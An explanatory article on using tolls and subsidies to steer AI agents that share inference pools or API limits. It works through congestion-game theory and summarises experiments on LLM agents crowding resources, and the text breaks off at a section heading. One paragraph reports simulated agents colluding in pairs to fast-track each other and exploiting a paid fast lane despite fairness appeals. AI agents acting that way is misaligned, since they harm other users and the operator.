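# Rewards or penalties for AI agents that share a resource: tolls and subsidies when the agents' types are unknown

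## The problem: many AI agents, one shared resource

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Every step needs computing capacity, and agents often draw it from a common source, such as a pool of processors that runs language models (an inference pool), an API with a limit on requests per minute, a search tool or a database. When too many agents use the same source at once, requests slow down or fail. Whoever runs the shared resource (the operator) can assign capacity directly, cap each agent's use, or change what each choice costs by charging agents for using a resource (a toll) or paying them to use one (a subsidy).

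Economists have studied this choice on roads since Arthur Pigou wrote about it in 1920, and computer scientists later applied the same mathematics to data networks. The mathematics also applies fairly easily to AI agents, but it is less settled whether their behavior matches its assumptions.

### How sensible requests overload a pool

Suppose a company runs an inference pool and admits a coding agent, a customer-service agent and a research assistant, each from a different vendor. Each vendor has instructed its agent to finish its own tasks quickly. When an agent sends a request to the fastest part of the pool, everyone behind it waits slightly longer, but that delay doesn't affect the agent or its vendor. If a request fails, the obvious move for the agent is to resend it immediately, which is bad for the pool when fifty others do the same in the same second.

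Small deployments already have this problem. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 in which 11 coding agents shared one API key. Three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the units of text that providers meter), although the API could have served all 11 one after another. The team estimates that a five-second gap between agents would have prevented the failures. In later simulations with a mock server and mock agents, five agents under a limit of 50 requests a minute all finished, while ten agents under the same limit all failed. The mock agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so this sharp difference is partly a result of how the simulation was designed.

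Retries can keep a pool overloaded long after the initial surge. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a case in which a main provider fails and 100 simultaneous requests move to a backup that accepts 15 a minute. The backup accepts a few and rejects the rest, which all wait exactly two seconds and return together, so the limit never has time to reset. Randomising the waiting times fixed the problem.

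Neither fix involved money. Agyemang and colleagues put a proxy between the agents and the API that queues requests, slows them down under load and retries failed ones without the agents seeing. In the contested scenarios, it cut the failure rate from 72–100% to at most 18%. An operator who controls the whole path from agent to server should do this first. Incentives become worth considering when the operator lacks that control because the agents belong to different organisations, can choose among resources, and know things about their own tasks that the operator does not.

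Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, treat this as a separate tier of deployment. Their example is a pool of API credit that resets daily. No agent has a reason to conserve it, the credit runs out early, and the modest users stall along with the heavy ones. They argue that voluntary restraint fails here, since an organisation that holds its agents back loses capacity to those that do not, and that the shared infrastructure has to enforce the limit through prices, quotas or rationing. (AI providers already cap requests and tokens per minute.)

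Instructions are a weak substitute for enforcement. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents competing for a cheap "fast lane" of GPU time, where a fee guaranteed a place in the queue. Pairs of agents sometimes fast-tracked each other and delayed everyone else. Across the paper's resource and market scenarios, warnings and appeals to fairness were often not enough to stop exploitation while it still benefited the agents. Because the fee was itself a price, the simulation hints that agents can also exploit a badly designed payment.

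### Two endpoints

In a congestion game, each agent picks resources, and each resource gets slower as more agents use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Pigou's old road example is the simplest instructive case, and it works just as well with servers.

Let the requests in a pool add up to one unit, and let each request be so small that it has no noticeable effect alone. Endpoint A is a fast cluster with little capacity: if a share f of the requests uses it, each of those requests waits f. Endpoint B is slow but large, and a request there waits 1 however many others arrive. Total delay adds up all the waiting. A share f waits f each and the remaining 1 − f wait 1 each, which makes

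total delay = f² + (1 − f).

An equilibrium is a division of agents among resources from which no agent gains by switching alone. As long as any requests go to B, f is below 1, so those requests would be faster at A. The only equilibrium therefore has every request at A, with a delay of 1. Total delay is then 1, the same as if A did not exist.

An operator who could place each request would send half to A and half to B. Total delay would fall to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, the lowest possible. No request would wait longer than before, since those at B would still wait 1 and those at A would wait only 0.5. But agents left to choose would not keep to this split, because any request at B could halve its wait by switching to A. When a share f of the requests is already at A, a new request there waits f and adds another f to the others' combined wait. Its agent compares only its own wait, f, with the wait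 of 1 at B, while the operator compares the full 2f with 1 and so stops filling A at one half.

Dividing total delay at equilibrium by the lowest possible total delay gives 1/0.75, or 4/3. The price of anarchy is the highest value of this ratio across all equilibria and all the networks under consideration. A value of 1 means that total delay at equilibrium is always the lowest possible. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) recounts that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, and that Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 for every congestion game whose delays increase linearly with use. Two endpoints are therefore enough to reach the highest ratio possible with linear delays in a network of any size.

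Servers tend to slow down gently under light load and sharply near saturation, which makes the loss greater. If the delay at A is f⁴ instead of f, all requests still end up at A and total delay is still 1. But the best division now puts about two thirds of the requests at A, with a total delay of about 0.47, so the ratio is about 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. The 4/3 figure is convenient for worked examples, but an operator should not use it to estimate how much delay crowding adds on real hardware.

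### Tolls, subsidies and what the operator cannot see

Payments enter the example by changing what each agent compares. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, write the cost of a resource to an agent as

delay + s × payment,

where the payment is positive for a toll and negative for a subsidy. The number s is the agent's sensitivity: how much weight it gives to one unit of payment compared with one unit of delay. To an agent with a sensitivity of 2, a toll of 0.3 counts as much as 0.6 of extra delay. To an agent with a sensitivity of 0.5 the same toll counts as 0.15. The operator's measure of success stays total delay, without the payments.

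An agent's type is everything about it that the operator cannot see, including its sensitivity, its need for the resource and its usual demand. The operator may know only the lowest and highest plausible values of sensitivity, S_L and S_U. The ratio S_U/S_L is called the spread. A spread of 1 means that all agents respond alike.

A driver's sensitivity to a road toll depends on income and hurry. A language model has no income, so its sensitivity depends on how someone set it up. A prompt that asks for the cheapest adequate answer produces a different response to a toll than one that asks for the fastest. Training also matters, for instance if it rewarded the model for finishing tasks without counting the expense. A budget can make the same agent ignore prices in the morning and respond strongly to them when the money is nearly gone. Sensitivity also depends on who pays the bill, since a vendor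 on a flat-rate contract has little reason to pass prices on to its agent. An agent that never receives the price has a sensitivity of zero, and Ferguson and colleagues' theory does not cover this case because it requires S_L to be greater than zero.

None of these settings is visible in a request. Two agents that run on the same model, call the same endpoint and send similar text can differ widely in sensitivity because their owners wrote different prompts.

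### Do AI agents miscoordinate?

The two-endpoint example predicts crowding among agents that know the delays and act in their own interest. In three experiments published in 2026, language models in similar situations used capacity badly, though for reasons that only partly match the theory.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents ran on old and very small models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters), the size Johnson expects in devices that work without a reliable connection. An agent that used the resource gained a point if demand stayed within capacity and lost one otherwise. An agent that held back gained a point only if the others overloaded the resource. Johnson compared simple populations, the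 simplest being agents that flip a coin weighted to match capacity, with populations that mix different models, adjust their behaviour over time and form groups. The mixed populations played 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points at every capacity.

The best population depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Below a ratio of about 0.5, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least. Above 0.6, the adaptive mixed populations brought overload close to zero. Johnson traces the crossover to blocs of agents that act together, typically two blocs of three and one loner. A bloc does little harm unless it is larger than the capacity. Agents could still win often when the resource was usually overloaded. At a capacity of one, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds, yet in the populations that formed groups, the agents that followed their own forecasts won 84.2%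 of the time. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so most of those wins must have come from staying away.

The language models in this experiment decide very little. Each one continues a string of digits that records recent demand. Outside code, which knows the capacity, converts the model's probabilities for the next digit into a chance of access, adjusts that chance for the agent's disposition and draws at random. The grouping rule is also code, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. The design does establish that correlated demand hurts most when capacity is scarce, but this would also be true of simple devices with correlated demand, such as thermostats. The experiment is weak evidence about a current agent that reads a status page and reasons about where to send its next job.

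Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, let larger models make the decision themselves. They told three or four agents the number of players and the capacity, showed them recent attendance, and asked each to maximise its own score under the same payoffs. With four agents and a capacity of two, a set of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents choosing by independent fair coin flips would overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

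That last figure is a harsh standard, because coin flips serve the operator's aim and the agents had a different one. Under these payoffs, an agent facing three coin-flippers wins far more often by requesting than by holding back. If all four request independently with a probability of about 0.65, none gains by changing its own probability, and the resource overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models thus came close to what self-interest alone would produce, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. The size comparison is shaky because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, their 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the prompts and the source of randomness along with the model. They also give no confidence intervals.

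The effect of the prompts is more useful to an operator. In groups of three larger-model agents with a capacity of one, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when a sentence in the prompt described the agent as cautious, which is about as good as calibrated coin flips. The rate was 81% when the sentence told the agent to expect past patterns to continue and 89% when it described the agent as optimistic, yet an operator would never see that sentence. Caution also had a drawback, since across all the runs the agents that requested least went an average of 73.5 consecutive rounds without service, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

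The models discussed above date from 2025 or earlier. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested five current models and found that idle capacity and overload can result from the same fault. Each of 16 agents had one job and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two. In a warm-up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to A. The ten that A turned away all went to B, which processed two jobs, and the remaining eight all went back to A. All 12 groups followed this sequence. The work took four rounds, but the agents could have finished it in two if they had divided themselves well between the servers.

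In the main test, server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine agents had one round left before their deadline and received a correct record of a recent success at A. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. If each agent had chosen A independently with the same probability, the best possible average was 7.40 jobs, at a probability of about 0.74. Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs, leaving B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs.

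Selfishness does not explain this crowding, because a self-interested agent that foresaw it would choose B. With eight others at A, an agent has a six-in-nine chance of service there and a certain place at B. In the two-endpoint example, everyone crowds onto A because no agent can do better by switching alone, but here each agent could have. Ignorance of the competition does not explain the crowding either, at least for Luna and Haiku, which still crowded after being told that nine agents remained. Differences between the agents did help Sol and Gemini. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number, with no instruction about its use, completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving the same number to a whole group did not help Sol, and Haiku kept choosing A regardless.

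The experiment made its nine agents as similar as possible by running them all on one model with identical prompts, whereas agents from several vendors would have different instructions and histories. The loss also disappeared for Luna and Haiku, the two models that Ezaki and colleagues tested on this point, when only six jobs were pending or when a second round remained before the deadline. The experiment is therefore most informative about fleets of near-identical agents under time pressure. The 11 coding agents on one key are an example of such a fleet.

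*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites studies in which language models playing rock-paper-scissors favoured some moves instead of mixing them evenly, which suggests they may not reach equilibria that depend on randomising. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents in two economic games tended to cooperate when they could, though the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* describes a game over shared computing resources in which some agents were told to consider what would happen if everyone acted by the same rule. This instruction sometimes helped, but the outcome was sensitive to the wording.

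An operator therefore has to check the assumption of equilibrium, which nobody has yet shown to hold for AI agents in general. The experiments by Johnson, by Mori and Johnson, and by Ezaki and colleagues show that agents can crowd a resource or leave it idle, but they included no tolls or subsidies, so they don't show how the same agents would respond to a price. A price presented to every agent in the same form might spread demand out or move the whole crowd from one server to the other.

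An operator who wants to correct the agents' choices in the two-endpoint pool can charge them for using A or pay them for using B. A charge and a payment of equal size change the difference between the endpoints by the same amount. But Ferguson and colleagues found that subsidies achieve more with small payments when all agents respond alike, and that tolls are more robust when the agents' sensitivity is unknown. The question is when and why the choice between a reward and a penalty affects more than who ends up with the money.

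## Setting a toll or a subsidy when all agents respond alike

Tolls and subsidies are easiest to compare when every agent has the same sensitivity, s, and the operator knows it. A company that runs a hundred copies of one agent, all with the same model, prompt and budget, comes close to this case. If s = 2, the operator can halve every payment and get the same response as from agents with s = 1. The examples below therefore use s = 1 and express payments in units of delay.

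### The marginal-cost toll

Let ℓ(f) be the delay at a resource that carries a load f. A new request waits ℓ(f) and also slows down the requests already there. Each of them waits longer by ℓ'(f), the slope of the delay function, and there are f of them. The marginal-cost toll charges the newcomer for this extra delay:

toll = f·ℓ'(f).

An agent's delay plus toll is ℓ(f) + f·ℓ'(f). The resource contributes f·ℓ(f) to total delay, and the derivative of that product is the same expression, so each agent's delay plus toll equals the amount by which its request raises total delay. At equilibrium no agent can lower this sum by switching resources, so the operator cannot reduce total delay by moving a few requests.

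If each delay function is also convex, meaning that its slope never falls as load rises, this division is the best possible, because if no small move can improve it, no large move can either. Server pools don't always have convex delay functions. A pool that starts extra machines when load passes a threshold gets faster at that point, so the toll no longer guarantees the best division.

In the two-endpoint pool, the delay at A is f and its slope is 1, so the toll at A is f. The toll at B is zero because the delay there never changes. An agent now compares 2f at A with 1 at B, as the operator would, so the requests split evenly and total delay falls from 1 to 0.75.

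The agents gain nothing from this improvement. Before the toll, every request waited 1. Now a request at A waits 0.5 and pays 0.5, while a request at B still waits 1. The operator collects the whole average saving of 0.25 per request, since half the requests pay a toll of 0.5.

The split also needs agents that don't all break ties the same way. At f = 1/2 both endpoints cost 1 with the toll, so no agent has a reason to prefer either. A toll that rises with load corrects crowding at A once it has formed, but identical agents that read the same price at the same moment could still move together, as they did without prices in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

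Economists also call this charge a Pigouvian toll, although Pigou never gave the formula for roads. In 1920 he recommended "a rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" against the crowded road. As McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou meant this example to illustrate a claim about industries with rising costs. The claim was wrong, and he dropped the road example from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s, and in 1956 Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten extended the toll to whole networks.

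Frank Knight showed in 1924 that a private owner of the better road would choose the efficient toll without any government involvement. The same holds in the pool. If the owner of A charges t, requests fill A until f + t = 1, so revenue is t(1 − t), which is highest at the efficient toll, t = 1/2. The most profitable toll is also the efficient one because B never gets crowded, which limits what A's owner can charge. An owner without such a competitor could charge more.

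### One split, many payments

A subsidy at B can produce the same split as the toll at A. Suppose the operator pays agents 1/2 for every request at B. A request at B then costs 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and a request at A costs f, so the equilibrium is again f = 1/2.

Ferguson and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence. Take any incentive T, which may be a toll, a subsidy or a mixture, and any number λ above zero. Replace T on every resource with

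λT + (λ − 1)ℓ.

An agent's cost was ℓ + T and is now ℓ + λT + (λ − 1)ℓ = λ(ℓ + T). Every option's cost is multiplied by λ, so the same option still has the lowest cost, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The factor has to be the same on all resources, since different factors could change which option has the lowest cost.

The term (λ − 1)ℓ is negative when λ is below 1. It refunds part of the delay, while the factor λ shrinks the original toll. Once λ is small enough, the refund exceeds the toll on every resource and the scheme has become a pure subsidy. In the pool, the marginal-cost toll with λ = 1/2 becomes f/2 − f/2 = 0 at A and −1/2 at B, which is the subsidy above. Other values of λ give the same split with different payments:

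| λ | Payment at A | Payment at B | Each agent's cost | Operator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 3/4 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

All payments are for f = 1/2, with tolls positive and subsidies negative. The payments at the two endpoints differ by 0.5 in every row. At λ = 3/4, the tolls from A pay for the subsidies at B, so an operator can achieve the best split and still break even.

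In the limit λ = 0, the operator refunds all delay, so every choice costs nothing and any split is an equilibrium. Just above zero, the theory still predicts the best split because it assumes that agents respond to any difference in cost. But these differences shrink in proportion to λ, so the prediction would fail for a language model that ignores small price differences.

### Why a subsidy does more under the same bound

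In practice, operators cap subsidies to protect their budgets and cap tolls to keep agents from leaving. Ferguson and colleagues express both caps as an incentive bound β, which limits the toll or subsidy on a resource to at most β times that resource's delay at every load. With β = 0.2, the toll or subsidy for a request that waits ten seconds is equivalent to at most two seconds of delay.

Their Theorem 1 states that, under the same β, the best subsidy never has a higher price of anarchy than the best toll. The proof needs only the equivalence and some arithmetic.

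1. Take the best toll within the bound. On each resource, an agent's cost lies between ℓ and (1 + β)ℓ.
2. Multiply every cost by λ = 1/(1 + β). No agent changes its choice, and each cost now lies between ℓ/(1 + β) and ℓ.
3. No cost now exceeds the delay itself, so the new scheme never charges anyone. It is a subsidy, and its largest possible size is ℓ − ℓ/(1 + β), which equals β/(1 + β) times the delay.
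4. That is within the bound β. The operator can therefore always find a permitted subsidy with the same equilibria as the best toll, and the best subsidy is at least as good.

(Ferguson and colleagues use a different λ when β is below 1, but this one works for every β.)

The converted subsidy also never reaches the bound. If every optimal subsidy must reach the bound somewhere, the converted one is not optimal, so the best subsidy is strictly better than the best toll.

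Agents respond to relative costs, and taking a percentage off one cost changes the ratio more than adding the same percentage to the other. For example, if two products have the same price, marking up the first by 50% makes it 1.5 times as expensive as the second, while discounting the second by 50% makes the first twice as expensive. A subsidy with bound β below 1 can do whatever a toll with bound β/(1 − β) can do. These bounds are nearly equal when β is small, but a subsidy of 90% corresponds to a toll of 900%.

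For delays of the form af + b, Ferguson and colleagues work out the best local incentives exactly. (A local incentive is one that the operator computes from a single resource's delay function.) Here b is the delay of an idle resource and a is the extra delay per unit of load. The best toll charges βaf, up to the full marginal-cost toll af at β = 1. The best subsidy pays βb, up to b/2 at β = 1/2. The resulting prices of anarchy are

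toll: 4/(3 + 2β − β²), for β up to 1;

subsidy: the same expression with β/(1 − β) in place of β, for β up to 1/2.

A toll therefore needs β = 1 to reach a ratio of 1, while a subsidy needs only β = 1/2. Without a toll or subsidy, the ratio is 1.333.

| β | Best toll | Best subsidy | Toll bound that would match the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.246 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.125 | 0.33 |
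| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The choice between a toll and a subsidy hardly matters at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, total delay can still be 6.7% above the minimum with the toll, while the subsidy brings it down to the minimum.

These are worst cases over all networks with such delays, and the two-endpoint pool reaches them at the right level of demand. With β = 0.25, the toll at A is 0.25f, so delay plus toll is 1.25f and requests go to A until f reaches 0.8. If demand is exactly 0.8 units, all of it goes to A and total delay is 0.64. The best division sends 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, for a total delay of 0.55, so the ratio is 0.64/0.55, or about 1.164. With one unit of demand, the ratio under the same toll is only 1.12.

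The gap widens for delays that rise more steeply. If the delay at A is f to the power p, the marginal-cost toll is p times that delay, so a toll needs β = p to reach the best split. A subsidy at B needs only β = p/(p + 1), as Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019) show in *Carrots or Sticks?*, an earlier version of the work. For f⁴, that means a toll of four times the delay at A or a subsidy of 80% of the delay at B. They did not determine which incentives are best for polynomial delays under tighter bounds, but conjectured that both tolls and subsidies would then use the full bound.

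### The size of a payment and the operator's bill

The advantage of subsidies depends heavily on how the operator measures a payment. In the pool, a toll of 0.5 per request at A produces the best split, and so does a subsidy of 0.5 per request at B. The payments are the same size, and the toll needs twice the bound only because β limits a payment relative to the delay where it applies, which is 0.5 at A and 1 at B.

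Suppose the operator instead capped payments at a fixed amount C per request, and each request used exactly one resource. Subtracting C from the payment on every resource would turn any permitted toll into a permitted subsidy. No agent would change its choice, because every option would become cheaper by the same amount. Adding C would likewise turn any permitted subsidy into a permitted toll. Neither instrument has an advantage under such a cap, so Theorem 1 is useful to an operator whose limit is a percentage of delay (or of a price that tracks delay).

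Tolls raise money for the operator, while subsidies cost it money. With one unit of demand, the toll raises 0.25 and the subsidy costs 0.25. If demand rises to ten units, the best division still keeps 0.5 at A and sends the other 9.5 to B. The toll still raises 0.25, but the operator must now pay a subsidy of 0.5 on each of the 9.5 units at B, or 4.75 in total, to reduce total delay only from 10 to 9.75. The subsidy stays within its bound of β = 1/2 in both cases.

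When demand is only 0.6 units, the best division sends 0.1 to B. The subsidy then costs 0.05, while the toll raises 0.25. Subsidies are cheap when few requests need to go to the subsidised resource, and expensive when most would have gone there anyway.

Combining a toll with a subsidy helps here as well. With ten units of demand, a toll of 0.475 at A and a subsidy of 0.025 at B produce the best split, and the toll raises exactly enough to pay for the subsidy. Ferguson and colleagues suggest recovering the money another way, by charging a fixed fee for joining and paying the subsidies as rebates on it. The fee doesn't change which resource agents choose, as long as they still join.

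A company that moves internal credits between its own teams can reasonably judge a scheme by total delay alone, since no money leaves the company. An operator that pays outside vendors also has to count those payments.

### Rebates when money has a cost

Maillé and Stier-Moses (2009), in *Eliciting Coordination with Rebates*, put the bill into the objective. To their knowledge they were the first to study formally how to compute the best rebates for a congestion game, and their motivating case was a city that pays commuters to leave their cars at home. Their operator minimises

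agents' costs after rebates + w × money spent on rebates,

where w is the weight on a unit of spending. At w = 1 the rebates cancel out and only delay counts. A larger w means that money is scarce.

In the two-endpoint pool, a rebate r on requests at B draws a share r of the requests there. Every agent's cost becomes 1 − r, and the bill is r × r. The objective is 1 − r + w·r², which is lowest at r = 1/(2w). At w = 1 the best rebate is 1/2. At w = 2 it is 1/4, so a quarter of the requests go to B, total delay is 0.8125 instead of 0.75, and the bill falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The smaller rebate achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in delay for a quarter of the money. Because the first few requests to leave a crowded endpoint help the most, a small subsidy may still be worth considering for an operator with little money.

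Maillé and Stier-Moses prove more generally that if w is below 1, the best policy refunds every agent's whole delay. If w is above 1 and each agent picks one of several parallel resources, at least one resource in use receives no rebate, and fewer than 1/w of the agents receive one. For linear delays, they also give a fast algorithm for setting the rebates. It computes a threshold from the delay functions, the total demand and w. Each resource whose idle delay exceeds the threshold gets a rebate of half the difference. They conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for general networks.

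They also stated part of the λ equivalence in a remark, where they list the mixtures that run from the marginal-cost toll to a full refund of delay and note that each supports the best division. Ferguson and colleagues' result covers any starting incentive, including those too small to reach the best division, and Theorem 1 depends on that generality.

Maillé and Stier-Moses call the weight w the most difficult number in their model to estimate. They suggest computing the best rebates for many values of w and looking at the trade-off between spending and delay. An operator of an inference pool could plot this trade-off from its logs if it has good estimates of the delay functions.

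### What the operator has to know

Brown and Marden point out in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations* that a resource's marginal-cost toll depends only on that resource's delay function and load. So the operator doesn't need to know the total demand, the other resources or the routes that agents can take. With linear delays, the toll af is the current delay minus the idle delay, and most operators already log both.

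The matching local subsidy, b/2, requires even less information. It depends only on the idle delay, not on load, so the operator can publish it in advance. However, the operator pays it for every resource that has an idle delay, including those that agents would use anyway. Suppose two endpoints have idle delays of 2 and 3. The local rule sets subsidies of 1 and 1.5. An operator that knows both endpoints, and knows that each request uses only one of them, can get the same split with subsidies of 0 and 0.5.

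Payments that the operator fixes once for a particular network need much more information. Brown and Marden note that fixed tolls can produce the best division, but only if the designer knows the whole network and the users' options and sensitivities. A fixed toll of 0.5 at A produces the best division as long as B's delay is 1. If a fault raises B's delay to 1.5, the best share at A becomes 0.75. The marginal-cost toll produces that share automatically, since 2f = 1.5 at f = 0.75. Under the fixed toll, every request goes to A, and total delay is 1 instead of about 0.94. A fixed subsidy of 0.5 at B also sends every request to A. The local rule restores the best share once the operator measures B's new idle delay and raises the subsidy to 0.75.

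Local rules also depend on the operator being able to price every crowded resource. If some of those resources belong to someone else and are free, the marginal-cost toll is no longer the best one. McDonald reports that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten concluded that the best toll is lower where a free road competes with the toll road, and higher where crowded free roads mainly feed into it. A free but crowded public API that agents can switch to is like the competing free road, so the operator should charge less than the marginal-cost toll.

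A planner can also start without knowing the delay functions or the demand. *Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* (2023) considers a planner who does not know how many travellers want to make each trip. The planner sees only the congestion that follows each set of tolls, some of which may be negative, and adjusts the tolls in response. An operator that learns this way experiments on live traffic, so its agents face delays caused by badly chosen early payments.

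## What unknown sensitivity does to tolls and to subsidies

An operator that serves agents from several vendors usually has to set its tolls or subsidies knowing only the range of possible sensitivities. The examples below use a range from S_L = 0.5 to S_U = 2, a spread (S_U/S_L) of 4. Several of the formulas below assume that S_L·S_U = 1, which is true of this range. An operator that knows both limits can always make it true by choosing a suitable unit of payment.

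### Two endpoints and a range of sensitivities

In the two-endpoint pool, a share f of the requests goes to A and waits f each, while the rest go to B and wait 1 each. Total delay is 0.75 + (f − 0.5)², so the loss depends only on how far f is from one half.

The operator needs to check only two populations, one where every agent has s = 0.5 and one where every agent has s = 2. Any mixture of sensitivities produces a share at A between the shares these two produce, so one of the two is always the worst case.

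Suppose the operator pays a fixed subsidy σ for each request at B. A request at B then costs an agent 1 − sσ, and requests fill A until f = 1 − sσ. With σ = 0.4, the share at A is 0.8 if all agents have s = 0.5 and 0.2 if all have s = 2. Total delay is 0.84 in both cases, which is 1.12 times the minimum. No other fixed subsidy has a better worst case, because a smaller one leaves more of the insensitive agents at A and a larger one moves more of the sensitive agents to B.

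A subsidy of 0.5 was ideal when every agent had s = 1. If every agent has s = 2, the same subsidy reduces the cost of a request at B to 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so they all leave A. Total delay returns to 1, the same as with no subsidy, but the operator now pays 0.5 for every request.

The marginal-cost toll does better. With a toll of f at A, a request there costs (1 + s)f, so the share at A is f = 1/(1 + s). This is 2/3 for s = 0.5 and 1/3 for s = 2, and the ratio is 1.037 in both cases. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, prove that the best constant by which to scale the marginal-cost toll is 1/√(S_L·S_U). That constant is 1 here, so no other multiple of f would do better.

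Much larger tolls nearly remove the loss. With tolls of 10f at A and 4.4 at B, the share at A stays within about 0.03 of one half.

| Payment | Share at A if all agents have s = 0.5 | Share at A if all agents have s = 2 | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| Subsidy of 0.5 at B | 0.75 | 0 | 1.333 |
| Subsidy of 0.4 at B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.120 |
| Toll of f at A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.037 |
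| Tolls of 10f at A and 4.4 at B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.0015 |

The toll of f does better than the fixed subsidy of 0.4 at B because it changes with load, not because it is a toll. When sensitive agents leave A, the toll there falls, which keeps more of them from leaving. A fixed toll of 0.4 at A would do exactly as well as the fixed subsidy, because agents would see the same difference between the endpoints.

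Fixed tolls are weak on larger networks too. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, consider agents that each choose one of several parallel resources with linear delays. They prove that fixed tolls cannot guarantee a ratio below

4/3 × (1 − q/(1 + q)²), where q = S_L/S_U,

even if the designer tailors the tolls to each network. For a spread of 4 this is 1.12, the same as for the best subsidy.

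Differences in sensitivity between agents do no harm by themselves in this pool. If half the requests come from agents with s = 0.5 and half from agents with s = 2, the subsidy of 0.4 produces the best split, since the sensitive half moves to B and the other half stays at A. The toll of f does the same. The operator loses only because it must choose a payment without knowing which population it will face.

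### Why large tolls cancel sensitivity and large subsidies magnify it

If the tolls τ are much larger than the delays ℓ, an agent's cost, ℓ + sτ, is close to sτ. The agent then compares s times one toll with s times another, so s does not affect its choice. The operator only has to choose tolls that lead to the best division when agents compare only tolls.

Brown and Marden's "universal" toll in *Optimal Mechanisms* does this by charging κ(ℓ + fℓ'), a multiple κ of the amount by which one more request raises total delay. An agent's cost is then

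ℓ + sκ(ℓ + fℓ').

Dividing by 1 + sκ doesn't change which option is cheapest, and leaves

ℓ + [sκ/(1 + sκ)] × fℓ'.

The factor in square brackets is the weight the agent effectively gives to the delay it causes others. The best division requires a weight of 1. With κ = 10, the weight is 0.83 for an agent with s = 0.5 and 0.95 for one with s = 2. As κ grows, the weight approaches 1 for every sensitivity above zero.

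Subsidies push the weights apart. The earlier rule that replaces an incentive T with λT + (λ − 1)ℓ leaves the choices of agents with s = 1 unchanged. For an agent with any other sensitivity, the new cost is

ℓ + s[λT + (λ − 1)ℓ] = [1 + (λ − 1)s]ℓ + λsT.

As long as the bracket multiplying ℓ is positive, dividing by it shows that the agent behaves as if the operator had kept T and the agent's own sensitivity had changed to

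s' = λs/[1 + (λ − 1)s].

s' is closer to 1 than s when λ is above 1, and further from 1 when λ is below 1. The table applies the rule to the marginal-cost toll in the pool, with tolls positive and subsidies negative.

| λ | Payment at A | Payment at B | s' for s = 0.5 | s' for s = 2 | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.33 | unlimited | 1.333 |
| 3/4 | +0.5f | −0.25 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 1.083 |
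| 1 | +f | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.037 |
| 2 | +3f | +1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.013 |
| 11 | +21f | +10 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.0006 |

An operator that tested these five schemes only on agents with s = 1 would see no difference between them.

The bracket is the share of the delay that still counts for the agent after the refund. In the first row it is zero for s = 2, so the refund cancels the delay completely. A slightly larger refund reverses the agent's preferences. If the operator refunds 60% of the delay at every endpoint, an agent with s = 2 values the refund at 120% of the delay. Its cost is then −0.2 at an endpoint with a delay of 1 and −0.6 at one with a delay of 3, so it picks the slower one. A toll proportional to delay can never cause this reversal, because it adds to the agent's cost from delay instead of cancelling it.

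Ferguson and colleagues prove that raising λ never makes the worst case worse, provided the range of sensitivities includes s = 1, which S_L·S_U = 1 ensures. If the range excludes s = 1, a higher λ can move the agents' effective sensitivities towards a value for which the operator did not design the toll.

### What tolls can achieve without a bound, and subsidies cannot

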